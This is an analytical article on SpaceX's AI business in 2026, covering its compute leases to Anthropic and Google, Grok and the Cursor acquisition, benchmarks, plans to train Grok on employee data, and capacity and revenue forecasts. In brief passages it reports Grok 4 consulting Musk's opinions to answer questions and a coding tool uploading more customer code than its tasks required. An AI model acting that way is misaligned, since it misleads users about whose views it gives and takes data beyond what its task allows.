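On 29 May, before SpaceX had sold shares to the public, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked the company what thought it had given to filing the Anthropic agreements as exhibits, which would have let investors read them. A company can normally keep ordinary commercial contracts out of its filings unless its business is "substantially dependent" on them.

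SpaceX's lawyers answered on 1 June, in a letter that Cape Fear Advisors quotes, and gave two reasons why the company did not depend on Anthropic. First, if the leases ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because AI developers were short of it, or SpaceX could use it for its own models. Second, they argued that the contract was not the kind a business depends on, since either side could leave on 90 days' notice without penalty.

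The second reason is weak, because a short notice period shows how quickly SpaceX could lose the money, not how badly it needs it. A shop that makes a third of its sales to one customer is more exposed if that customer can leave at any time. In another post, *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors compared the $15 billion a year that Anthropic had then agreed to pay with SpaceX's total 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion. It objected that SpaceX presented the contracts as central when it sold shares and as routine when the regulator asked about them. The lease has more than doubled since then.

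In August SpaceX reported $14.1 billion of "contracted sales" from its computing leases, although the Anthropic and Google contracts were worth about $75 billion if they ran to the end. Under the June terms, payments for the months when neither customer could leave add up to about $12 billion, assuming that Google was bound until March 2027. SpaceX most likely left out everything a customer could still cancel.

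The first reason, that other tenants would take the chips, is much stronger. Google signed a month after Anthropic and reportedly wants more, and Anthropic more than doubled its order within six months. As long as developers are competing for capacity, SpaceX could probably lease the chips again within a few months, though perhaps at a lower price and with some idle in the meantime.

But SpaceX's ability to find new tenants depends on why Anthropic leaves. If Anthropic leaves because it has built its own cheaper data centers while everyone else is still short of chips, SpaceX should find replacements. If it leaves because demand for AI has fallen, other developers will be cutting back too, and the clause will protect SpaceX least because it will be looking for tenants in a bad market. Meanwhile, SpaceX cannot cancel many of its own commitments. The Primer Desk made this mismatch its main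 criticism of the AI segment, where SpaceX's capital spending was $15.8 billion in the second quarter.

SpaceX could also take the chips back for Grok, but that would replace the rent only if Grok could earn as much with them. In late November, Udinmwen reported that Musk had warned engineers that they could be fired for wasting chips, and that renting the chips out might be more profitable than developing new AI. If renting is more profitable, SpaceX would lose money by taking the chips back, at least at first.

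Musk has presented the clause as a protection for SpaceX. "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's," he wrote on X in May. In another post, reported in Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, he explained that he thought SpaceX might need the compute back, and that the companies might renew at a higher, lower or unchanged price, or not at all. He also wrote that SpaceX could reclaim the chips if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Fortune (2026) noted that this condition was missing from the press release and might not be in the contract. SpaceX has little need for it, because once the initial periods end it can give 90 days' notice for any reason. This also leaves Anthropic dependent on a competitor's goodwill.

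### Whether Anthropic is likely to leave

Anthropic has a clear financial reason to leave. It reported in its amended filing of 2 November that it had bought $5.0 billion of computing capacity under short-term commitments in the third quarter, and that this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts. It named this expense, along with $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations, as a main cause of its $567 million operating loss. One quarter earlier, it had an operating profit of $974 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

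Anthropic did not name the seller, but Customer B paid SpaceX the same amount, $5.0 billion, in those three months. Anthropic plans to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as its own dedicated sites open. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, therefore expects Anthropic to give up the SpaceX leases first, but calls this an assumption.

The full fee of $3.1 billion a month adds to the pressure, because SpaceX alone will cost Anthropic $9.3 billion a quarter. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing from all suppliers and had revenue of $17.0 billion. It can afford the lease if its sales keep growing quickly, but few companies would keep paying that much if they could get the same computing for less.

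Anthropic may stay in Memphis because the alternatives arrive late. Of its roughly $895 billion in computing commitments, about $214 billion is for arrangements that one side can still end or that depend on the supplier finding money, buildings or permits. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of that by September 2027, months after it could first leave SpaceX. It also has firmer commitments, including $29.2 billion due in 2027 and $44.4 billion in 2028 to suppliers such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft, compared with $37 billion for a full year at SpaceX. Anthropic could replace much of the SpaceX capacity by 2028, but doing so in the spring of 2027 would be difficult unless its growth slowed sharply.

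In November, after reports that Anthropic might stop renting after mid-2027, Musk replied on X that SpaceX would be happy to have the compute back but that he expected the opposite, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026). Anthropic seems unlikely to end both agreements early. More plausibly, it will use its right to leave to bargain, and either pay less per chip from mid-2027 or give up only one of the agreements. Either outcome would hurt a segment that earned a profit of less than 6% on its revenue.

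### Musk's warning about neoclouds

A *neocloud* is a company whose main business is renting out AI chips. It typically borrows to buy the chips and repays the loans from the rent. If a large tenant leaves or rents fall, the debt remains while the chips lose value. SpaceX's AI segment now works in much the same way, and Musk has tried to persuade investors that SpaceX is safer than other neoclouds.

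On 25 October, Musk wrote on X that lenders had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centers. He predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among the more than 200 neoclouds, meaning most would fail early. He expected SpaceX to survive because it also has Starlink and its rockets.

He has a point about survival, because SpaceX could keep paying its bondholders even if its AI tenants disappeared. Starlink's segment had operating income of $2.4 billion in the third quarter, and the $25 billion of bonds that SpaceX sold in June cost it about $1.5 billion a year in interest, by the rates that The Primer Desk lists. Lenders seem to agree. The day after his post about the debt markets, the Chinese financial site that published 杨's article carried a report that SpaceX had, according to Musk, completed $40 billion of debt financing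 for chips.

However, Starlink could not pay for the expansion. Each quarter, SpaceX spends more than six times as much on AI equipment as Starlink earns in operating income. If the rent stopped, SpaceX would probably survive, but it would have to borrow far more or build far less. The forecasts in Musk's August talk all assume that it keeps building.

A shortage of credit for neoclouds could help SpaceX keep Anthropic as a tenant. Several of Anthropic's future suppliers are neoclouds of the kind Musk described. Lambda has to secure a lease on a building before $34.9 billion of its contract can go ahead, and Nscale has promised only its best efforts to find financing. If such suppliers cannot borrow, Anthropic will need the Memphis chips for longer, and SpaceX will face fewer competitors for other tenants. Musk therefore had a commercial interest in his gloomy forecast. But lenders may also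 be pulling back because they doubt that AI developers will keep paying today's rents. If they are right, SpaceX's own rents would fall too.

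## Grok, Cursor and the plan to train on SpaceX's own data

Musk told staff in August that SpaceX had to succeed in AI software as well as hardware, and argued that this would be for the good of humanity. SpaceX also has a commercial reason. It collects the same rent from Anthropic however much Anthropic's customers pay to use Claude. If SpaceX had a model that people wanted as much as Claude, it could keep everything customers paid to use it.

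Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of what a leading model adds. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in about $1.70 for each dollar it spent on computing. At that ratio, the chips it rented from SpaceX for $5.0 billion helped it bring in about $8.6 billion. Research, staff and other costs exceeded the difference that quarter, so owning a leading model is not yet clearly more profitable than renting chips to a company that has one. But owning a model leaves more room to grow, because a developer that learns to serve twice as many users from the same chip keeps the gain, while the chip's owner earns only the rent fixed by the lease.

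Musk has estimated that training Grok would take about 10% of SpaceX's computing capacity. He wants 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027, so training would use about one gigawatt, roughly the combined capacity of the two Memphis sites in June 2026. SpaceX could rent out the other 90% or use it to run Grok for paying customers, depending on how well Grok sells.

### What the software side sells

Grok began as a chatbot, and SpaceX sells monthly subscriptions to it. The two plans cost $30 and $300 in July 2025, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*. Other companies can connect software to the model and pay by the *token*, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word. For Grok 4.6, tbreak lists a starting price of $2 per million tokens sent to the model and $6 per million that it generates. X sells advertising and subscriptions, and Cursor, the coding tool,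 also charges by subscription.

On the day it posted the talk, SpaceX launched Grok Bot, a set of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step. According to The Next Web, each agent has its own cloud computer and signs in to apps to do its work. SpaceX does not report Grok Bot's revenue separately.

Cursor brought in $608 million between its purchase in mid-August and the end of September, according to 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), which cites SpaceX's filing. That is much more than its June sales rate implied. Without Cursor, AI revenue in the third quarter would have been about $60 million less than all other revenue.

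With X's advertising and the Grok and X subscriptions included, software revenue comes to about $1.7 billion, less than a quarter of the AI segment's total. Two thirds of that $1.7 billion came from advertising on a social network and from a company SpaceX had owned for seven weeks. Grok's sales are still a small fraction of Anthropic's.

### Why SpaceX bought Cursor

Some engineers at SpaceX had been slow to adopt Grok for writing code because rival tools worked better, and some at xAI used Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026), which cites people familiar with the matter. In his first address to Cursor's staff, around 15 August, Musk said that xAI had "fallen behind", according to a report by The Information that Gizmodo relayed.

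Cursor gave SpaceX a product that developers already paid for, along with records of how they edit code and which suggestions they accept. Sacra's *SpaceX Buys Cursor to Own Coding Stack* names these records as part of the reason for the deal. They are valuable because they show whether a model's suggestion was good, which finished code on the internet rarely does. In return, Cursor expected SpaceX's chips to let it build models that were stronger and cheaper to run.

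SpaceX paid the $60 billion in its own shares. At the sales rate of those first seven weeks, about $4.6 billion a year, the price was 13 times annual revenue. SpaceX doesn't keep all of that revenue, because Cursor also offers models it buys from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell competing coding tools. If a Cursor user switches from Claude to Grok, SpaceX does the work on its own chips instead of paying Anthropic for it.

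SpaceX risks losing customers who wanted a choice of models. Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, points out that developers picked Cursor partly because it seemed neutral between models. OpenAI had announced that it would cut off Cursor's access on 12 November. It has extended the deadline without giving a new date, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). On 30 November SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build but kept its *agent harness*, the software that lets a model read files, run commands and check results. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, credits the harness with making Cursor popular. Grok Build still offers models from Anthropic and Google, which suggests that SpaceX does not expect Grok alone to keep its customers.

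The new name previously belonged to SpaceX's own coding tool. In July, a security researcher found that the tool was uploading far more of customers' code than its tasks required. SpaceX promised to delete all the user data it had received up to then. According to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), some developers might still need to replace passwords and access keys stored in their code.

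### Grok's releases and its standing

In May, after SpaceX leased the first Colossus to Anthropic, Krietzberg (2026) asked in *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* whether Musk was giving up on building the best models and turning to renting out computing power. On 9 July, Musk wrote that Anthropic was "obviously currently the leader in AI" (Washington Examiner, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*, 2026). But SpaceX had released Grok 4.5 the day before. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it was the first Grok model trained together with Cursor, and Musk described it as comparable to Anthropic's Opus models but faster and cheaper.

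Grok improved quickly over the summer. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently and combines the results into one index, scored Grok 4.6 at 61, five points above Grok 4.5 and 23 above Grok 4.3, from the spring. Most of the gain came with Grok 4.5. Cursor's data probably helped, though a larger model or a longer training run could also explain some of it. Grok 4.6 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and came just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 63 and Claude Fable 5 at 62.

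In the talk, Musk said Grok 4.6 was about a week away, and SpaceX released it on 12 August, the day after posting the video. His estimates for Grok 4.7 were less accurate. On 12 August he said it should be ready in three to four weeks, according to Newsquawk's *SpaceX (SPCX) CEO Musk says Grok 4.7 is significantly better than 4.6*. He later promised it for about 12 September, and it arrived on 21 September.

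He also said that Grok 4.7 would surpass every existing model, as The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 4.7 model in 10 days to outpace rivals* reported, and in September he predicted that SpaceX's model would soon hold "pole position". SpaceX's own figures at the launch, in SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), do not bear this out:

| Test | Grok 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
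| Coding (CursorBench 4.0) | 46.3% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
| Coding (DeepSWE v1.1) | 71.0% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| Electrical engineering (EEBench) | 64.0% | 39.4% | 56.4% |
| Long office tasks (AA-Briefcase v1.1, a rating) | 1,657 | 1,487 | 1,678 |
| Long command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 38.0% | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| Legal work (Harvey benchmark) | 19.6% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| Clinical reasoning (HealthBench Professional) | 56.7% | 60.5% | 62.1% |
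| Price per million tokens generated | $6 | $20 | $50 |

Grok 4.7 came first on two of the seven tests and Fable 5.1 on four, including CursorBench, which is named after SpaceX's own product. The table uses an older OpenAI model. SpaceX compared Grok 4.7 with the newer GPT-6 Astra only in charts covering three tests of office work and engineering. Grok beat Astra on one of them, GDPval, which draws its tasks from professional jobs.

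Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 joint first on both its main indices. It has since rebuilt its intelligence index around a new set of nine tests, so Grok 4.6's August score of 61 cannot be compared with current scores. Competitors have kept releasing models, including Google's Gemini 4 Neon in November. In late 2026 Grok is a strong, cheap model a little behind the best, a much better position than in the spring. Musk's next deadline is the end of the year, when Grok 5 is due.

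Many customers may be content with that. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) quoted investment strategist Sonali Basak, who argued that a company can succeed without the most powerful and expensive model. But Grok's low price weakens the case for selling software rather than collecting rent. SpaceX has to sell more than eight times as many generated tokens as Anthropic to earn the same revenue, and it benefits from those sales only if Grok costs far less to run.

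There is some evidence that it does cost less. In August, Artificial Analysis found that Grok 4.6 finished long office tasks in about half as many steps as Opus 5 and read a quarter as much text. But SpaceX's price advantage over OpenAI has already narrowed. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $30 per million generated tokens when Artificial Analysis compared prices in August, and $20 in SpaceX's table six weeks later.

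### The plan to train Grok on SpaceX

Musk told employees that SpaceX would train Grok "on the sum total of all SpaceX information", and added, "So in a way, it will be trained on you." He called them some of the best people on Earth and said that Grok would inherit their "thoughts and ideas and beliefs", which he thought was good. He meant this as an argument about safety, reasoning that if an AI takes after the people it learns from, one that learns from good people should care about humanity.

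He did not say what information he meant. It could be only engineering drawings and test results, or also emails, chat messages and recordings of people's screens. Basenor's *Musk*, a July post on a retailer's blog, mentions only engineering data, which is weak evidence for the narrower meaning. SpaceX has not said how it would collect the information or whether staff can refuse, and it did not respond when The Next Web and Hong asked for comment. Tech Brew noted that Musk also urged staff to use the company's AI to help "make it better", so some of the data would probably come from their conversations with Grok.

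The word "all" is hard to take literally, because US export rules restrict who may receive technical data about rockets. SpaceX could hardly put that data into a model that people abroad can use. It could train a separate version for its own engineers, but then the public Grok would benefit much less from their work.

The Next Web argued that SpaceX needed agents to meet its revenue forecast, and needed staff data to build them. That was wrong about September, when AI revenue depended on rent from Anthropic. It is more plausible as a description of what SpaceX would need to earn more from its chips than it gets in rent.

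### Whether a model inherits good values

Company records could teach Grok a lot about engineering. A model learns from text by predicting what comes next and adjusting itself when it is wrong. To predict the next line of a report on a failed valve, it helps to know why valves fail and how experienced engineers narrow down the cause. Little of what SpaceX knows about this is on the public internet. According to Tech Brew, developers can also use records of people at work to build simulated workplaces, where an agent attempts realistic tasks and learns by trial and error.

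Values are much harder to pass on this way. Most work records show what people did for their employer but little about how they would treat a stranger. Some also show people at their worst. A model that learns to predict a long email argument learns to write both sides, including that of a manager who dismissed a safety concern, and nothing in the text marks which person to imitate. Developers settle that later by rewarding some kinds of answer over others and writing instructions for the model. Grok has presumably already trained on an enormous amount of internet writing by kind and thoughtful people, so SpaceX's files would add very little.

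Grok's history is a problem for Musk's argument. In 2025, Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions when answering some questions, and Grok had a record of other misbehavior. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that xAI blamed some of these incidents on employees who had bypassed its review process to modify the chatbot. If that is true, a few xAI employees with access, the kind of people Musk now wants Grok to resemble, could change how it behaved regardless of what it had learned from everyone else.

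In practice, SpaceX seems to rely on ordinary methods that don't require a virtuous workforce, rather than on inheritance. It credited Grok 4.7's gains to a larger base model and more *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. For safety, it cited "an entirely new safeguard stack" and reported that 3.3% of risky requests got through in its own cybersecurity test.

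Employees could influence Grok's values more directly if SpaceX asked some of them to write example answers or to judge which of two replies was better. Training would then reward what they judged to be good. But SpaceX could do that with a few hundred volunteers and without anyone's emails.

### Meta's attempt

Meta had started something similar in April, when it began recording employees' mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and screenshots under a program called the Model Capability Initiative. It wanted to teach agents how people use computers, and a spokesperson told the BBC that its models "need real examples of how people actually use them." Meta said it had safeguards and would not use the data in performance reviews.

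About 1,600 employees eventually signed a petition against the program, according to Hong. Then the tracking data leaked inside the company. The Next Web reported that private conversations and performance data had become visible to the whole workforce. Meta paused the program in late June, less than two months before Musk announced his own plan.

The leak was a failure to control who could see the data, and SpaceX could avoid repeating it with tighter access controls. But a model trained on private messages can sometimes reproduce parts of them for anyone who prompts it in the right way, even if access to the original files is restricted. To prevent that, SpaceX would have to remove sensitive material before training, which is difficult across everything the company has written since 2002.

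## Ten gigawatts of computing and $300 to $500 billion a year

SpaceX's AI revenue depends on how much computing capacity it has and how much that capacity earns, whether it rents its chips to Anthropic or runs Grok on them. Musk told staff he expected 10 gigawatts of compute by the end of 2027, up from 1.4, with each watt bringing in $30 to $50 a year. Revenue from that capacity would be $300 billion to $500 billion in 2028, the first full year at that level. SpaceX's revenue in 2025 was $18.7 billion.

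Musk has since raised the target. On the third-quarter earnings call on 20 October, he said he would be surprised by less than 13 gigawatts at the end of 2027, according to Cape Fear Advisors. He also saw a small chance of more than 20 gigawatts.

SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity on 30 September, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026). Johnsen, the finance chief, expected either nearly 2 or nearly 2.2 by the end of October (the published transcripts differ), and Musk expected 2.5 to 3 by the end of the year. SpaceX was then installing about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips a month. Cape Fear Advisors estimated that each chip draws 1.4 to 2.0 kilowatts, including its share of the surrounding equipment. At that rate, SpaceX would add 0.28 to 0.4 gigawatts a month, and it probably had about 2.3 to 2.5 installed by early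 December.

SpaceX's nameplate figure counts every installed chip, running or not, and leaves out cooling and electrical losses. Ten gigawatts of compute therefore needs more than 10 gigawatts of electricity.

### What a watt earns

Musk first gave the $30 to $50 range on the August earnings call, when an analyst asked whether SpaceX could keep charging such high prices. According to SpaceX's transcript, he was talking about Rubin chips, Nvidia's next generation, and said, "It's just a guess." A week later he gave staff the same range for all 10 gigawatts and said "probably", as quoted in *SpaceX could make $500 billion in 2028, Elon Musk says*.

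The Anthropic lease offers one check. Under its June terms, Anthropic paid about $46,000 a year for each chip, or $23 to $33 a year per watt if each chip draws 1.4 to 2.0 kilowatts. Some of Anthropic's chips are older than the GB300 and probably draw less power, so the price per watt is more likely to be near the top of that range.

SpaceX's accounts imply a lower figure. AI revenue excluding advertising was $7.02 billion in the third quarter, or $28.1 billion annualized. SpaceX had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity when the quarter began, so that works out to $20 a watt. This figure is rough because capacity grew during the quarter and the revenue includes Cursor and subscriptions as well as rent.

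| Basis | Yearly revenue per watt |
|---|---|
| Musk's forecast | $30–50 |
| Anthropic's lease, June terms | $23–33 |
| AI revenue without advertising, over June capacity | $20 |
| The same revenue over September capacity | $17 |
| The same, also without Cursor | $15 |

The lease and the accounts differ mainly because SpaceX does not rent out all its capacity. It leases about half and uses the rest itself, according to *算力狂飙、星舰高飞！SpaceX财报会* (2026), an account of the October call on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. The leased half brings in about $6 billion a quarter, which works out at $28 to $34 a watt. Cursor and the subscriptions earn less than $10 a watt on the other half, some of which earns nothing directly because SpaceX uses it for training.

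Musk's price is therefore close to the actual revenue per rented watt in 2026. His estimate is weaker in applying that price to all 10 gigawatts. With the same split and prices, 10 gigawatts would bring SpaceX about $200 billion a year, which is still more than ten times the whole company's revenue in 2025.

He gave two reasons to expect higher prices. The supply of memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, was growing by about 20% a year while demand was growing by 200% or more. Models were also getting more useful work out of each watt, so even an H100, a chip from 2022, might one day do work comparable to a human engineer's.

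But customers' own revenue limits what they can pay. Anthropic took in about $1.70 in the third quarter for each dollar it spent on computing. To pay $50 a watt each year at that ratio, it would have to take in $85 a watt. That may be possible. SemiAnalysis, a chip and data center research firm, has put the revenue available from AI computing at $100 million a year per megawatt, or $100 a watt. Today's rents also reflect a shortage, and Eastmoney, a Chinese financial news site, reports that SpaceX prefers short deals. Shorter leases should keep its prices high while chips are scarce, but expose it to lower prices sooner if the shortage ends.

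SpaceX would also need far more customers. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent an annualized $40 billion or so on computing from all its suppliers. Even the low end of Musk's forecast, $300 billion a year, is more than seven times that.

### The bill for 8.6 more gigawatts

The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors made two estimates of the cost of a gigawatt from SpaceX's figures. The lower one, $22.5 billion, comes from the most favorable reading of the company's spending plan for the fourth quarter. The higher one, $34.5 billion, is everything the AI segment had spent on long-lived assets up to September, divided by 1.7 gigawatts. It overstates the cost of finished capacity because it includes spending on sites still under construction. The newsletter put the neocloud CoreWeave at about $30 billion a gigawatt and one project of its rival Nscale at about $37 billion.

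SpaceX may well build more cheaply than those companies, since it works fast and supplies much of its own power. The lower figure still looks optimistic because it leaves out equipment SpaceX acquired through leases, which came to $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. SpaceX's unpaid bills also rose by $5.0 billion in the third quarter.

Adding the 8.6 gigawatts needed to go from 1.4 to 10 would cost between $194 billion and $297 billion. SpaceX's AI segment had capital expenditure of $15.8 billion in the second quarter and $16.4 billion in the third. At that pace, SpaceX would need three to almost five years to spend the required amount, rather than the 18 months it had.

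Spending is speeding up. In August, Johnsen said the whole company would spend about as much in each of the next two quarters as the $18.4 billion it spent in the second. By October, he expected it to spend $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter. If AI's share stays at 84%, about $30 billion of that will go to AI. SpaceX would have to spend $36 billion to $63 billion on AI in each quarter of 2027 to reach 10 gigawatts. Cape Fear Advisors estimated that Musk's newer target of 13 gigawatts would cost between $225 billion and about $362 billion in 2027.

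Analysts expect spending on this scale, but later. Before the October call, they forecast $197.4 billion of capital expenditure for the whole company in fiscal 2028, up from about $70 billion in 2026, according to Gerut. The 2026 figure is out of date, because SpaceX's fourth-quarter plan would take the year's total to at least $83 billion. The 2028 forecast includes $22.8 billion for Connectivity. If the rest went to AI, SpaceX could add five to eight gigawatts of computing that year.

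Johnsen justified the spending by saying that new computing equipment pays for itself in less than a year. Bavto (2026), who covered the call for a data-center website, pointed out that SpaceX had not defined which costs it was counting. At $30 a watt, a gigawatt brings in $30 billion a year, so Johnsen's claim is about right if he was comparing rent with construction costs and ignoring running costs. If SpaceX keeps 60 cents of each dollar of rent after running costs, which is close to the whole company's recent margin before depreciation, payback takes 15 to 23 months. That is still much shorter than the 10 to 15 years Bavto gives as the traditional horizon for leasing out data-center space.

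### Where the money would come from

SpaceX had $100 billion in cash and securities at the end of June, thanks to its share offering and a $25 billion bond sale. It burned $16 billion in the second quarter, according to Peers in *SpaceX Reports Lots of Red Ink and Makes Big Promises*.

The biggest financing since the talk came in November. The investment firm Apollo and the bank Goldman Sachs priced about $44 billion of notes to buy Vera Rubin chips and related equipment for SpaceX, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo, Goldman Sachs Price Approximately $44 Billion in SpaceX GPU Notes* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX turns to Apollo and Goldman Sachs for record Nvidia GPU financing*, called it the largest deal of its kind. It is probably the same financing, then about $40 billion, that Musk described as complete in October.

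星島日報's *SpaceX發行320億債券* (2026) divides the deal differently, into $32 billion of bonds and a further sum in bank loans. The newspaper says the arrangement was meant to protect SpaceX's investment-grade credit rating, which lets cautious investors hold its debt. EconoTimes says leases will start once the chips arrive in the first half of 2027, which suggests a separate entity will own the chips and rent them to SpaceX. SpaceX will still owe a fixed rent, whatever happens to its own tenants.

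Investors wanted high returns for the risk. The June bonds carried an average interest rate of 5.9%, and by August those due in 2056 were trading at about 90 cents on the dollar, according to Tunguz. In October, DiMauro and Hoffman (2026) reported in *SpaceX $40 billion debt deal gets pricey as AI fears spread* that the chip financing was becoming more expensive. The banks still found enough buyers to enlarge the deal, perhaps partly because of the high yield.

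SpaceX could plausibly pay for 10 gigawatts if its tenants stay. By a rough estimate, it will start 2027 with $60 billion of cash and the $44 billion for chips. It expects revenue of $33 billion to $37 billion in the first quarter, according to 东方财富网. If revenue stayed at that level all year and the 60% margin held, the business would generate about $84 billion more, bringing the total to almost $190 billion. Reaching 10 gigawatts would take $144 billion to $251 billion in 2027, and rockets and satellites would take about $13 billion more. SpaceX could therefore end the year anywhere from about $30 billion ahead to $75 billion short. This estimate excludes interest, tax and purchases of radio spectrum.

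For 13 gigawatts, the shortfall would be roughly $50 billion to $185 billion, so SpaceX would have to borrow heavily even if everything else went well. Analysts already expected its debt to reach $350 billion in 2029, Gerut reported. The calculation also relies on rent from Anthropic and Google, both of which have the right to leave during 2027.

### Power, permits and chips

In August Musk said memory was the factor limiting AI computing. By October he was telling investors that electricity, cooling and buildings were holding the industry back more than chips were. *SpaceX pushes AI scaling into industrial realm* (Yu, 2026) also identified power equipment as the constraint.

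SpaceX plans to build more power and cooling than its chips need. Chips cost much more than the equipment around them, so leaving a turbine idle costs less than leaving chips without electricity. Musk set a tentative target of 20 gigawatts of power by the end of 2027, but told analysts that about 15 was more likely because perhaps a quarter of the projects would run late.

In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, SemiAnalysis analysts Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) counted 3.6 gigawatts under construction in early November and more than 9 gigawatts of capacity at sites they had identified. They concluded that 13 gigawatts was possible. According to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute*, they considered this doable "if the stars align."

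Their strongest evidence is the speed of construction. One building in Memphis took about five months, and they expected another, just across the state line in Mississippi, to take about four. At that pace, SpaceX could start a building in the spring of 2027 and still fill it with chips before the end of the year. The 1.7 gigawatts installed in September and the 3.6 under construction add up to 5.3, so SpaceX would have to start at least another 4.7 by about the middle of 2027 to reach 10.

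Power is further behind. Knuhtsen and colleagues found just over 8 gigawatts of power under Musk's control, which is less than the sites they had identified would need. They wrote that SpaceX often finds the power for a site after construction has started.

Much of that power comes from gas turbines beside the data centers, which spares SpaceX a long wait for a grid connection. In 2025 SemiAnalysis reported that Solaris, which supplies mobile turbines, expected to have more than 1.1 gigawatts running for xAI by the second quarter of 2027. The NextBigFuture blog post *Morgan Stanley Agrees SpaceX Can Deploy 8 Gigawatts of AI Data Center*, a weaker source, lists twelve larger turbines on order from the South Korean manufacturer Doosan, totaling about 4.6 gigawatts. SpaceX is also casting its own turbine blades to avoid waiting for suppliers.

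At Colossus II, SpaceX is installing batteries that can store 5.9 gigawatt-hours, enough to supply one gigawatt for about six hours. They can smooth out sudden changes in demand, but the turbines still have to generate the electricity.

Permit disputes and neighbors' complaints are harder to resolve quickly. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, xAI used truck-mounted turbines to get around both permitting and the grid, and opponents have asked a court to shut down turbines at Colossus II for lack of permits. SpaceX has also been trying to buy hundreds of nearby homes, partly to settle noise complaints and partly to house construction workers. If a court stopped the turbines, the chips would still count toward nameplate compute, but SpaceX could not earn rent from them without another source of power.

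SpaceX also needs more people on site. In early October it offered employees 20% extra pay for six-week assignments in Memphis and Southaven, Mississippi, according to an internal email that Business Insider reported and EconoTimes cited.

Musk has committed SpaceX to buying its chips only from Nvidia. He told analysts that SpaceX had an understanding with Nvidia to receive "a very significant percent" of Nvidia's chips in 2027. Cape Fear Advisors estimated that the purchases would equal 29% to 58% of Nvidia's annualized revenue, compared with 16% for Nvidia's largest direct customer. The share will be smaller if Nvidia's sales keep growing, but Nvidia would still have to favor SpaceX over longtime customers.

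In October Musk said SpaceX would keep installing about 200,000 chips a month through 2027, or 2.4 million in the year, 东方财富网 reports. Each chip would have to draw about 3 kilowatts to take SpaceX from 2.5 or 3 gigawatts to 10. That is 50% more than the highest estimate for the GB300, but Rubin chips do need more power than the GB300. At 2 to 3 kilowatts each, SpaceX would finish 2027 with about 7 to 10 gigawatts. Adding 10 gigawatts in the year, as Musk now predicts, would require more than 4 kilowatts per chip or much larger deliveries. His August target of 10 gigawatts in total is ambitious but possible, while the total of about 13 implied by his new prediction looks unlikely.

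### $100 billion in December and $1 trillion by 2030

On the August call, SpaceX set a target of $100 billion in annualized revenue for December 2026, or $8.3 billion in that month. It also moved up its internal forecast of $1 trillion in revenue from 2031 to 2030. The $1 trillion is revenue for the full year, not one month's revenue annualized.

The December target depends mainly on contracts. Besides Cursor and the Anthropic and Google leases, Johnsen counted $6.7 billion of computing contracts that SpaceX signed in July, to be paid over six months starting in October. When Musk said SpaceX would reach the target by doing basically nothing, he can only have meant signing no new contracts, because the company still had to finish the data centers and hand over the capacity.

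On the October call, the company kept the target. The estimate below uses the lease terms for Anthropic and Google. It assumes that Connectivity keeps growing as it did in the summer, that Cursor, advertising and subscriptions stay at their latest known rates, and that Space falls back somewhat from a strong third quarter.

| Source | Estimated revenue in December |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $3.1 billion |
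| Google | $0.9 billion |
| Connectivity | $2.2 billion |
| Space | $0.4 billion |
| Cursor | $0.4 billion |
| Advertising, subscriptions and other sales | $0.4 billion |
| Total | $7.4 billion |

That is $89 billion annualized. The extra $6.7 billion averages $1.1 billion a month and would raise the annualized total to $102 billion if it came from other customers, but the table already includes it if it was an early part of Anthropic's larger lease. SpaceX is therefore close to its target and more likely than not to reach it if Anthropic gets all its capacity on time. At the target, the AI segment would earn $23 to $27 for each watt SpaceX expects to have installed, short of Musk's $30.

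SpaceX seems to expect to pass the target easily, since it forecasts revenue of $33 billion to $37 billion for the first quarter of 2027, an average of at least $11 billion a month. The sources in the table and the extra contracts account for less than $26 billion of the quarter's revenue, so SpaceX must be counting on at least $7 billion from growth or unannounced leases. The company doesn't publish monthly revenue, so investors may have to rely on Johnsen to say whether December reached $8.3 billion.

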